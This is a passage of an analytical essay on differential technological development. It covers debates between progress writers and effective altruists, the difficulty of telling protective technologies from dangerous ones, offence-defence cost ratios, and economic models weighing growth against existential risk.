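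A member of the progress community went further in *The Crux*, an essay answering Crawford's question. The writer accepted that anyone willing to work on either growth or safety should currently work on safety, and did not think Progress was "winning any arguments against EA". The essay also reports Cowen's view that betting on futures with less than a 2 percent chance is a form of Pascal's wager, in which a vast payoff outweighs the small chance of getting it.

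To test this, the writer imagined a society choosing between two sets of policies. The first gives 1 percent growth and a 2 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years, while the second gives 2.5 percent growth and a 1 percent chance. If the society survives, it founds a vast and lasting civilisation. Expected value overwhelmingly favours the safer policies, but civilisation almost certainly dies under either set, and faster growth makes people much richer in the meantime. The writer did not know which set Cowen would choose.

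A cut-off like this is hard to apply to DTD because a single grant or rule rarely changes the total risk by much. A commenter on Crawford's crux post observed that one donation to a campaign for science funding almost never decides the vote, though the campaign as a whole may have a good chance of winning. Unless a 2 percent threshold applied to the combined effort, it would rule out most individual contributions to progress as well as to safety.

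### Thiel on stagnation

The investor Peter Thiel thinks that stagnation is more dangerous than innovation. According to Hartree, Thiel told an effective altruism conference in 2013 that a rich world that continues to stagnate is on a one-way path to apocalypse. He argued that people at least have a chance if they start innovating again, despite the grave risk of finding a "black ball", Bostrom's name for an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Hartree took Thiel's worry to be political.

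This argument has some merit. One commenter on Crawford's crux post said progress writers had persuaded them that a society's politics become unhealthy when it stops growing. The commenter found this worrying, because growth has to end eventually and politics will have to survive that. But nobody in these threads estimated how much a percentage point of growth reduces the chance of a major war, so readers couldn't weigh the danger Thiel described against the others.

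Thiel's argument is also much stronger against slowing everything than against slowing a few things. In a long comment under Crawford's post, one reader argued that centuries of stagnation are worth taking seriously but are much less likely than other existential risks, and that energy, agriculture and most of medicine have relatively little effect on existential risk. A government could remove obstacles to growth in all of these fields while delaying the most dangerous work in synthetic biology. The commenter favoured some delay there because known technology cannot yet produce bioweapons that would kill most of the world's population, and if that ability comes later, better defences and law enforcement may be ready for it. But the commenter wanted the restraint to be narrow, since it would compete for effort with better laboratory safety, treaties and countermeasures.

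### The need for coordination

The blogger Applied Divinity Studies took part in both discussions and was unimpressed by how the progress community reasoned about existential risk. On 13 October 2021 the blogger replied to Hartree that DTD depends "way more than EA/XR people tend to think on global coordination". The blogger did not elaborate, but had earlier given one example of a compelling argument for speed, the danger that less careful AI developers might overtake those in the United States and Britain.

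The point applies mainly to restraint, since any willing funder can begin work on a vaccine. Even so, a country that holds back alone can achieve something. Suppose it does a third of the world's research on a technique that is ten years away, and then stops. If everyone else carries on as before, the technique takes fifteen years. If its researchers move abroad and rivals increase their spending, the delay could disappear, and the technique would then arrive first in a country that may be less careful. So how much restraint makes sense depends on how other countries will respond, which the definition of DTD leaves out.

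The blogger Applied Divinity Studies argued that species-wide coordination had become possible for the first time. In the past, a society that declined a technology would lose to a more aggressive neighbour, but the blogger argued that if the United States and China agreed on AI, no third party would be able to overtake them. The blogger also suggested recruiting many more skilled immigrants to the United States, especially Chinese scientists, as a policy that both movements might like. This would probably speed up American research, but recruiting AI and biotechnology researchers in general would not favour protective work in either field.

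### Crawford's objections

Crawford has engaged with DTD more than any other progress writer. Asked about it in an EA Forum Q&A, he said that something like it was generally in the right direction and much better than slowing progress across the board. He thought technology probably creates risk by default, because people usually pursue power, speed or abundance, but makes the world safer when they consciously aim for safety.

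Crawford was less confident that people could do this well in advance. When X-rays were new, the public worried that men would use them to see through women's clothes, and nobody worried about burns or cancer. Alexander Fleming did foresee that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed them for years anyway. Crawford wanted people to get better at both predicting dangers and acting on the predictions.

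Crawford's main reservation was about the reason for DTD. Ord had written that speeding up protective technologies might work where preventing a risky one was too difficult. Crawford replied that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should not want to prevent them: "We want them, we just want to have them safely."

For many technologies this is right, and it favours safety technology over delay. People want aircraft that don't crash, and would gain little from having no aircraft. But the principle gives less guidance when the safe version takes longer to develop than the dangerous one. If a gene-synthesis machine is ready now and reliable screening for it is five years off, people must either wait or accept five years of risk. Crawford wrote in his crux post that a short moratorium on a field can make sense while people work out its safety problems, and that this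 had already happened once or twice in genetics.

The crux post compares humanity to passengers in a car. Both movements want to reach the destination, but longtermists want better steering before anyone accelerates, while progress writers think the car is already slowing down. Crawford asked whether longtermists would accept any sacrifice for even the smallest reduction in existential risk. If faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, he thought, failing to speed up would be close to a global catastrophe. He suspected longtermists of falling for "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so large that someone who multiplies its probability by its value hands over their wallet.

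Most of the longtermists who answered denied that the probabilities were tiny. One guessed that the AI safety community could reduce existential risk by about 3 percentage points. Most also denied wanting to slow progress in general. They thought progress was good or neutral, but that safety was a more urgent use of the next dollar.

Under Daniel's post, Crawford said he kept hearing "a kind of generalized fear of progress" when he had expected to hear about specific safety measures. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that the fear was confined to a few areas, such as some kinds of biology and artificial general intelligence. Crawford thought it far more obvious that people could raise economic growth by 1 or 2 points a year than that they could prevent an AI catastrophe, because economists have history, data and chances to try again. Shah conceded that safety researchers might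 be ten times as likely to discover that they had worked on the wrong things, but not a thousand times. He noted that nobody can run a controlled trial on global economic growth, whereas researchers can train an AI system and test a safety proposal on it within hours or weeks.

Another reply to the crux post used a simulation to show why the two sides struggle to settle whether progress is good by default. It assumed that the quality *Q* of the world's large projects follows a bell curve. A good project adds value equal to *Q*<sup>3</sup>, but a bad one does harm in proportion to the seventh power, because destroying is easier than building. Progress as a whole did slightly more harm than good when the average project was 0.6 standard deviations better than neutral, and slightly more good than harm at 0.7. The writer acknowledged that the exponents were invented. But if a difference that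 nobody could measure can change the answer, it makes more sense to argue about particular projects than about progress as a whole.

### The *Asterisk* dialogue

Crawford returned to the argument in June 2024 with Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, they agreed that people can steer technology as well as speed it up, and Crawford said that there is no single dial of progress. He complained that he heard far more praise for DTD in the abstract than analysis of what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he argued, the idea quickly turns into calls to slow, pause or halt a whole field, and he thought this was happening in AI.

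Unusually for this debate, Crawford then said which policies he would accept. For AI, he supported thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, plans by developers for handling their systems as they grow more capable, and stronger defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposed licences for chips or training runs, and any new agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, especially one that demanded proof of safety. His position is somewhere between funding protective technology and delaying risky technology, because he would ask developers to do quite a lot but would not let a regulator stop them until they had done it.

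Collier did not defend a particular level of restraint. She had no objection in principle to regulators, and thought aviation showed how competent ones can help an industry. But she considered the heavy regulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake, one that grew out of reasonable fears about bombs and fallout. People who warn about a real danger, she said, cannot easily control the size of the response. This is a serious difficulty for advocates of moderate DTD, because a frightened public may adopt a different version from the one they argue for.

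Effective altruists and progress writers readily agreed on what to build. Far-UVC, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, appeals to effective altruists as a defence against engineered pandemics. Crawford wanted it because it might nearly eliminate ordinary respiratory disease, which also lowers productivity at work. He also supported monitoring wastewater for new viruses and screening DNA orders, though these mainly guard against rare disasters. A funder who wants allies outside effective altruism could reasonably start with protective technologies that have everyday benefits. But progress writers would probably support many of these without any principle of differential technological development, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would give up for safety.

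Crawford developed his broader philosophy in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He published its later chapters online during 2025 and announced that December that MIT Press would publish a revised version. The Foresight Institute's *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control* describes his "solutionism" as an optimism that acknowledges risks and works actively to solve them. On climate change, for example, he wants people to go beyond stopping the warming and aim to control the climate, with a kind of thermostat for the Earth. This fits his earlier replies on DTD, since it treats a dangerous side effect of progress as a reason for further invention.

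### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Progress writers worry that DTD will lead to too much restraint. In December 2021, two scholars of existential risk, Cremer and Kemp, made nearly the opposite criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They asked why a field that blames new technology for most of the danger so seldom considers stopping that technology. They suspected that the field's leading writers assume technology is unstoppable, and then recommend DTD as the only option left.

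Cremer and Kemp doubted that differential technological development was more feasible than outright bans and moratoriums, which are simpler. To put technologies in the safest order, somebody has to work out, years or decades before they exist, which ones will be dangerous. Governments around the world then have to slow some and speed up others, although the technologies are connected. Cremer and Kemp cited the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification as a case in which countries seem to have curtailed research successfully.

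This is a good argument against any plan to arrange all technologies in a precise sequence, but few supporters of DTD propose one. The objection about foresight also applies to bans, because a government has to know what to ban. A foundation can pay for better vaccines without worldwide regulations. The criticism is strongest against people who use DTD as a reason not to consider bans at all. Bostrom came close to that in 2002, even though his own definition includes slowing dangerous technologies.

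A commenter on the EA Forum complained that the paper called the case for DTD unclear without discussing it, although more than twenty people had reviewed drafts, about half of whom were there to disagree. Cremer answered that arguments for DTD existed, some on the forum, but that no peer-reviewed evidence supported making it a cornerstone of policy on existential risk. She added that the paper took no position on whether DTD was right. The commenter had a point, since a paper should describe a case it finds unconvincing. But Cremer's narrower claim was hard to dispute at the time, because supporters had made most of their arguments in books, blog posts and comments.

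Sandbrink and colleagues have since published a peer-reviewed journal article (2024), meant to inform government research budgets, regulators, philanthropic funders and companies. They cautiously found that DTD is sometimes workable, but did not show that it works better than a ban. In September 2024 Cremer and Kemp republished their critique as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

### The prices people name

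By the end of these exchanges, the two movements disagreed little in principle about DTD. Both want better biosafety in laboratories, more technical work on AI safety and faster development of defences, and neither wants to slow technology as a whole. Crawford suggested that each side mostly regards the other's work as good, or as fine but unimportant, though he did not think that explained the whole disagreement. The two sides still disagree about how much risk people can deliberately remove and whether a regulator should be able to make developers wait.

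Both of those are questions of degree, yet hardly anyone in the debate names an amount. One reply to Crawford's crux post did name one for spending, citing Ord's suggestion that the world should spend about 0.1 percent of its income on reducing existential risk. That is roughly what the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps a thousand times what it was spending on reducing existential risk in 2021. Research and development of all kinds receives about 2 percent. Even after such an increase, safety would get about one dollar for every twenty that go to research, which progress writers could probably accept easily.

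The figures for delay are far more extreme. Applied Divinity Studies quoted Bostrom's 2003 estimate that, for a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Crawford asked whether a reduction of 0.001 points would then be worth 10,000 years, and the blogger said yes, at least in the abstract. Another commenter refused to accept a delay of 10 million years for 0.001 points. This refusal is compatible with Bostrom's estimate, because the delay is a thousand times longer than the 10,000 years in Crawford's example.

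At Bostrom's rate, delaying all progress by a year would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one in a billion. No one can measure a change that small, and almost any restriction that reduces the risk at all would justify its delay. A regulator therefore can't use the rate to choose between a delay of six months and one of thirty years.

People who discussed realistic delays did not say how long they would be. Crawford accepted "short-term" moratoriums without giving a maximum length, and the commenter who wanted to delay parts of synthetic biology did not say by how much. On spending, one longtermist admitted that they would devote a few million dollars entirely to existential risk, but not trillions, and did not know at what amount they would change their mind.

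## Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

However strongly people pursue differential technological development (DTD), they have to target the right technologies. A small grant to the wrong laboratory does little damage, but a worldwide programme that speeds up the wrong technology, or holds back the right one, could cause the disaster its supporters feared. Strong versions of DTD therefore need somebody to sort technologies correctly in advance, and inventors are not always good at this. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. Sandberg, who tells the story, adds that people have made the same false claim about many other weapons.

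### Five disputed cases

Nielsen found that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective, and that many on each side think the answer is obvious. He gives five examples.

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and hit back. It lets one country devastate another, but its purpose is to deter nuclear attacks. A missile shield, such as the one Ronald Reagan proposed, only stops incoming missiles, yet many analysts thought it would make war more likely. A country behind a good shield has less to fear from retaliation and therefore more reason to strike first, and its rival might act rashly in response. Anyone who believes that second-strike forces keep the peace therefore has a reason to regard a shield that defeats them as dangerous.

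Brain-computer interfaces might help people think well enough to keep up with advanced AI. They might also let companies, governments or hackers influence what people think. Nielsen expects the outcome to depend on choices engineers make during development, such as who controls the system and how secure it is.

Nielsen counts vaccines as protective on balance. But a government could deny them to a group it wanted to harm, and an army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could release a disease with less risk to them.

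Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could limit global warming. It could also disrupt the Indian monsoon, as the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned, and with it the food supply of a large part of the world. Nielsen cites Bostrom as someone who treats geoengineering as obviously offensive, but Bostrom's advice in 2019 was narrower. He opposed forms that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own. That advice would not cover a method that needed a government's budget and a fleet of aircraft. People disagree less about geoengineering once they say which version they mean.

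Bostrom's own classification now looks doubtful. In 2002 he listed an early superintelligence, intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance as ways to reduce a broad range of risks, and saw a strong initial case for pursuing the last three "as vigorously as possible". Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as DTD, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He wonders whether people classify technologies according to whichever danger is getting attention, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. But he also finds it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate defences.

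A small donation to the technologies on the 2002 list would have changed little, but a government that pursued them with the urgency of the Manhattan Project might have sped up the development of the technology that Bostrom later became known for warning about.

Nielsen thinks some current technologies are easy to classify, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. Even flame retardants need some care, since builders once valued asbestos for its fire resistance.

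### The mathematics of stealth

Sometimes nobody can see a risk because it depends on inventions that do not exist yet. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962), a mathematical treatment of how edges scatter radio waves. He later said that senior Soviet designers had been "absolutely uninterested in my theories", according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*. The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971.

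*Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, by the historian Peter Westwick (2021), recounts that American designers, especially at the aircraft company Northrop, recognised Ufimtsev's work as a major breakthrough. An aircraft's shape affects its visibility to radar more than its materials do, and Ufimtsev had filled a gap in the theory that designers used to calculate the effect of a shape. But they also needed powerful computers to solve the equations for a whole aircraft. The shapes that worked were often so unstable that a pilot could not react fast enough to fly them without a computer's help. A censor would have had to foresee all of this to see the danger in 1962.

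A censor strict enough to stop the book would also have stopped a great deal of harmless physics. Soviet science would have suffered too if the Americans had been equally strict, because Ufimtsev was reading their unclassified papers on the same subject.

Stealth aircraft are themselves hard to classify. They are attack weapons, but some American analysts argued in the 1980s that stealth and precise conventional bombs could replace nuclear weapons for many tasks. That would have made stealth a substitute technology, one that provides the same military benefit with less risk to civilisation. The substitution did not happen, because the armed forces were too committed to nuclear deterrence. Westwick concludes that a technology's strategic implications may become clear only after the technology exists, and that an adversary may notice them first.

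### When foresight works

Sandberg uses the same story to show how badly prediction can fail, but he does not give up on it. He thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is good and that a new, long-lived environmental toxin is bad. He expects foresight to work better in three situations:

- *The risk follows from a defining feature.* This is how physicists foresaw the power of nuclear weapons.
- *The technology improves in small steps.* DNA sequencing has become cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so people can predict that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible.
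- *The technology spreads slowly or unevenly.* Engineers could watch how people died in cars and then add seat belts, airbags and crumple zones.

An experiment to make a dangerous virus more transmissible is easy to classify as risk-increasing. The procedure is intended to make the virus more dangerous, so a regulator can recognize the risk without predicting what anyone else will invent. Virologists and their critics still disagree about whether the knowledge is worth the danger, so classifying the experiment doesn't settle whether a government should fund countermeasures, delay the work or ban it.

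Ufimtsev's book is a hard case because it meets none of Sandberg's conditions. Nothing about the scattering of waves is inherently dangerous. The improvement was a leap, since designers had to reduce an aircraft's radar signature ten-thousandfold to cut the distance at which radar could detect it tenfold. Outsiders could not watch the technology spread because the United States kept the programme secret until 1980.

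Slow diffusion also helps less against catastrophes than against car crashes. Engineers learned from many thousands of crashes, but nobody should plan to learn about engineered pandemics that way. For the risks that most worry supporters of DTD, a dangerous defining feature is probably the most useful of the three signs, since people can recognise it before anything goes wrong.

### The offence-defence ratio

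Some writers hope to settle such questions by comparing costs. The offence-defence ratio is the cost of a given attack divided by the cost of defending against it. If an attack costs $3 million and stopping it costs $1 million, the ratio is 3, which favours the defender. A ratio below 1 favours the attacker. On this approach, a technology is protective if it raises the ratio.

The same technology can lower the ratio at first and raise it later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both models, growing investment favours offence when spending is low and defence once spending is high enough.

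A simplified version of the cyberattack case shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw in some software, and the defender repairs it in time if she finds it. If their searches are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

$$p(1-p)$$

When both sides have poor tools and *p* is 10 percent, the attacker succeeds 9 percent of the time. Better tools that raise *p* to 50 percent for both sides increase the attacker's success rate to 25 percent. If the tools keep improving until *p* is 90 percent, the rate falls back to 9 percent. A regulator who judged the tools when *p* was 50 percent would call them dangerous and might stop their development just when the attacker's success rate was highest. The same problem could arise with AI systems that search for software flaws.

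### "Naive defensive acceleration"

The ratio of attack to defence costs also depends on who the attacker and defender are and what the attacker wants. Seizing half of a country may cost three times as much as defending it, while the ratio for seizing all of it is only 1:1, because a small population cannot guard the whole territory. A 2026 essay uses such examples to criticise "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety from new technologies depends mainly on speeding up defences. The essay treats Buterin's d/acc as the standard argument for defence.

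The main example begins with two rivals, one on a plain and the other in the mountains. If the plains country attacks, the ratio is 3:1, because mountains are easy to defend. If the mountain country attacks, the ratio is 1:6, because the plain is exposed and the mountain country has built its army for attack. The author multiplies the two:

$$\frac{3}{1}\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The result is below one, which the author takes to mean that both countries will prefer to attack. The mountain country has the advantage whichever side attacks, but each country is in a better position if it is the one attacking.

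The plains country then spends billions on walls along its borders. An attack from the mountains now costs as much as the defence against it, so the ratio for that attack rises from 1:6 to 1:1 and the product rises to 3:1. Both rivals now have a reason not to attack.

But a third country, on the coast, has been hiding a stock of highly contagious biological weapons. It never used them because the disease would have come back across the border and killed its own people. The walls make that much less likely. The balance between the coastal and plains countries is now 1:50, and the author combines it with the other by taking a geometric mean:

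$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{1}\times\frac{1}{50}}\approx\frac{1}{4}$$

The walls protected the plains country from one neighbour, but the system as a whole now favours attack.

This result depends on several assumptions. One is that multiplying the ratios shows what both countries prefer. Each ratio compares one country's costs with its rival's, but a government that is choosing between attack and defence needs to compare its own costs. Write *A* for the cost of attacking and *D* for the cost of defending, with *p* for the plains country and *m* for the mountain country. The product is then

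$$\frac{A_p}{D_m}\times\frac{A_m}{D_p}=\frac{A_p}{D_p}\times\frac{A_m}{D_m}$$

If the product of the two ratios is below one, attack must be cheaper than defence for at least one country, but not necessarily for both. Suppose the plains country would pay 3 to attack and 24 to defend, and the mountain country 4 to attack and 1 to defend. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is still 3:1 when the plains country attacks and 1:6 when the mountain country does, so the product is one half. Attack is cheaper than defence only for the plains country, but one such country may be enough to start a war.

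The biological attack depends on the walls stopping infected people and on the coastal country being hostile. The author grants that enough movement across the border, or an alliance between the two countries, might remove the problem.

The answer also depends on how the conflicts are averaged, and the author says the right way to combine them is an open question. Equal weighting gives 1:4. Giving the mountain border nine-tenths of the weight would produce about 1.8:1 in favour of defence, although a pandemic could be so deadly that it deserves most of the weight. The author also never states the balance with the coastal country before the walls went up. If it was already worse than about 1:8, the walls improved the average.

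The figures are weak evidence, but the mechanism is real. A defence can remove what was holding an attacker back, as a missile shield removes the fear of retaliation and a vaccine removes the fear of infection. Classifying a defence therefore requires asking what its owner and its owner's enemies will feel free to do once it exists.

The author still supports much defensive work, and considers some of it in biology and AI very promising if people pay attention to scale, execution and politics. A lone terrorist with a pathogen is a relatively simple case, since it is clear who is attacking, and widely available vaccines and treatments would make a pandemic much harder to cause. The author expects defences to be less effective at restraining great powers, and wants more effort put into alliances and institutions that can investigate and stop threats.

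Research on international relations partly supports this caution. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that the record of military technology and organisation suggests "a surprising reversal" of the usual theory that wars are more likely when attack has the advantage.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, and worst somewhere in between. A modest improvement in defence could therefore harm states that start from a strong offensive advantage, while a very large one would help them. This poses a problem for moderate versions of DTD, although the model covers armies, not terrorists or laboratory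 accidents.

### Whether the balance shifts at all

Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones would matter less if technology rarely changed the balance between attack and defence, as Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on progress, argued in 2023. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, despite the arrival of tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of a million without any noticeable change in biological attacks.

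Tabarrok suggests that attackers must also defend themselves. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that favours attack does not give either side a lasting lead. Defenders also adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for almost any protection that cost less than the carrier.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that deaths in war are a poor measure of the offence-defence balance, because a strong defence can make wars longer and deadlier, as it did in the First World War. The balance also differs between pairs of opponents, and an attacker may need only a temporary advantage, since people who have lost their country gain nothing if the conqueror later has to defend it.

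O'Keefe also pointed out that the worst conflicts have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several in each century since have. A commenter suggested that wars had come to involve more countries without becoming more destructive for each one. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the global death rate. This is a fair objection to using the trend to measure how destructive weapons have become, but it does little to reduce concern about a catastrophe that reaches every country at once.

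A long-run average of the balance between attack and defence can hide large swings, as the history of stealth aircraft shows. Westwick describes a "long seesaw" between air attack and air defence since the First World War. By the early 1970s radar had tipped it decisively towards defence. In January 1991 American stealth aircraft flew through Iraq's formidable air defences and bombed Baghdad, and Iraq shot down none of them during the war. The advantage had reversed within two decades, and it stayed reversed long enough to help decide a war.

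Tabarrok's evidence is most reassuring about rivals of similar strength that have time to copy each other and adapt. It is less reassuring about a small group with a pathogen, because such a group has no territory to hold and may not care whether it survives. In *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (August 2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. The absence of large biological attacks so far may be due more to how few people have tried than to how well anyone could stop them.

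### Defence in every domain

Even if people classified every defence correctly, their defences might still have a gap. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that if terrorists and other rogue actors had access to advanced AI, defensive acceleration could prevent catastrophe only if defences were effective "in all relevant domains", since an attacker can target the weakest one. Threats of retaliation would not deter someone who was willing to die. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

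Requiring defence to hold in every domain is a demanding standard. If there are ten domains, and defence has an independent 90 percent chance of holding in each, the chance that it holds in all of them is only about 35 percent. With three domains it is 73 percent. The conclusion depends on in how many domains a failure would be catastrophic, because a society can recover from many kinds of attack. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks, and that controls on the supply of dangerous technology could make it more workable.

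They make a strong argument against relying on defence alone, but it does not show that defences are a poor use of money. Closing nine gaps out of ten still helps if attackers differ in their skills and equipment. A worldwide halt also has to work almost everywhere, so a comparison should hold both to the same standard.

### What uncertainty means for strength

Doubt about whether a technology is protective or dangerous favours a weaker version of DTD if the harm of a wrong choice grows faster with effort than the benefit of a correct one. If both grew in proportion to effort, the best policy would be to push as hard as possible whenever the expected benefit exceeded the expected harm. Harm seems likely to grow faster in large programmes, because they crowd out alternatives and their staff and suppliers resist closing them.

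Let *s* be the strength of a policy and *p* the probability that its supporters have classified the technology correctly. Suppose that being right brings a benefit *bs*, while being wrong does harm *hs*². The expected result is

$$pbs-(1-p)hs^2$$

which is highest when

$$s=\frac{b}{2h}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best strength for the policy is then proportional to the odds of being right. If confidence falls from 90 to 60 percent, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, and the policy should be only a sixth as strong. The exact figure depends on assuming that harm grows with the square of effort, but a modest loss of confidence can justify a much larger cut in the policy's strength.

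Governments can also limit the harm by making mistakes easier to correct. Nielsen wants people to regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work still counts as DTD, using independent judgements from diverse sources. He suggests historical studies of technologies that surprised people, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. If officials review a policy every five years and have a 50 percent chance each time of noticing that it is mistaken, a bad policy will last ten years on average.

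Reviews can also lift justified restrictions. If each review has a 10 percent chance of doing so, a justified restriction has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten reviews. That risk may be acceptable for a restriction on brain-computer interfaces, because a government could restore it, but it would be reckless for a restriction on a pathogen that could end civilisation if anyone made it even once. A restriction of that kind should end only once a vaccine works, rather than at a scheduled review.

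Reversibility also complicates the usual ranking of DTD policies, in which funding seems milder than delay. A government can lift a delay, though this won't help people who died waiting for a treatment. If it stops funding a research programme, scientists will still know what the programme has published. When nobody is sure whether a technology is protective, a short delay may therefore be easier to undo than a large grant. This risk is small when funding air filters, which reveal nothing about how to make a pathogen, but large when funding research into how a virus might evade vaccines, even if the researchers want only to build better vaccines.

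## What economic models say about slowing down and speeding up

Whether delay makes people safer depends on the type of risk. Delay prolongs exposure to a state risk, such as the yearly danger from nuclear arsenals. But it can reduce a transition risk, the one-time danger of moving to a new technology, if people use the extra time to make the move safer.

Economists have built two groups of models that weigh these risks against the benefits of progress. They use the first to study whether a society should want more progress overall, and the second to study how fast to release a single risky technology, which is closer to the decisions that DTD calls for.

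### The price of risk in a richer society

Charles Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, compared research to Russian roulette. In the Stanford economist's simplest model, each generation decides whether to do research. It will probably raise consumption by a fraction *g*, but it has a small probability *π* of killing that generation. Research is worthwhile if, approximately,

$$g>\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

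where *c* is consumption, *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing it brings and *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from a little more of it. The last fraction is the value of a period of life, measured against what a person consumes in that period. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and research has a 1 percent chance of disaster, it must promise growth of more than about 6 percent.

The result depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When *γ* is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and the value of life rises faster than consumption. Poor generations then accept the risks of research, until a generation is rich enough to have little more to gain and stops the research.

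Research in this model never makes anyone safer, so stopping it is the only protection. In Jones's fuller model, scientists can work on ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives, which is very close to the choice in DTD. Let *β* be the percentage by which the death rate falls when people buy 1 percent more life-saving goods. If *γ* is greater than 1 + *β*, the best policy moves an ever larger share of scientists into life-saving work, and consumption grows more slowly than it could, perhaps at 1 percent a year instead of 4. If *γ* is less than 1 + *β*, scientists should shift toward work that raises consumption.

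Jones estimated from death rates and health spending that *β* is below about 0.3. Many estimates of *γ* are above 1.3, though some are below 1. Health's share of American research spending also rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, as the model would predict for a high *γ*. This is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because patients pay for medicines that help them personally, whereas a company that makes a pandemic less likely mostly helps strangers. Jones deliberately set that problem aside.

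Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied the same reasoning to AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. Society should keep running it until

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, *g* is the growth rate with AI and *δ* is the annual risk of extinction. Jones put *v*(*c*) at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year at a risk of 1 percent, the ratio is 10, and society should continue until people are rich enough for *v*(*c*) to reach 10.

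With a *γ* of 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity runs a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a *γ* of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. Doubling the annual risk to 2 percent lowers the ratio to 5, and society should then never start, even with a *γ* of 1. The answer therefore depends heavily on the risk figures, both of which Jones describes as "completely made up".

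In a second model, where AI carries a single extinction risk and *γ* is 2, Jones found that longer lives justify more risk than greater wealth does. In the model, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, but up to 29 percent if AI also halved the death rate. Caring more about the future lowered the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when AI made people infinitely rich but no healthier, and raised it from 30 to 91 percent when AI also halved the death rate, because longer lives make every later population larger. Jones notes that these calculations treat a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject.

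Jones also left out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* added pauses to the model. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, a coding error had produced the wrong pause lengths, and the best pause was longer than zero under some assumptions.

### Getting through danger faster

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of DTD. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that speeding up all technology evenly usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. In their basic model, the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. Let *A* be the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) the annual risk at that level and *Ȧ* the speed at which technology advances. The probability that civilisation survives indefinitely is

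$$S=\exp\left(-\int\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA\right)$$

Speed is in the denominator because a faster society spends less time at each level. If a stretch of progress takes 50 years at a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the total risk is about 10 percent. Making the same progress in 25 years, at the same annual risk, reduces the total to about 5 percent.

In this model, stagnation is the worst choice because even a small annual risk eventually destroys a society that never escapes it. In the paper's example, a disaster returns the world to the technology of 1924. The annual danger might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

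Speed helps only if the annual risk eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The authors' reason for expecting it to fall is the one Jones gave for the shift towards life-saving research, that richer people will give up more for safety. They let a planner choose *x*, the fraction of possible consumption that society keeps, so that consumption is *Ax* and the annual risk is

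$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

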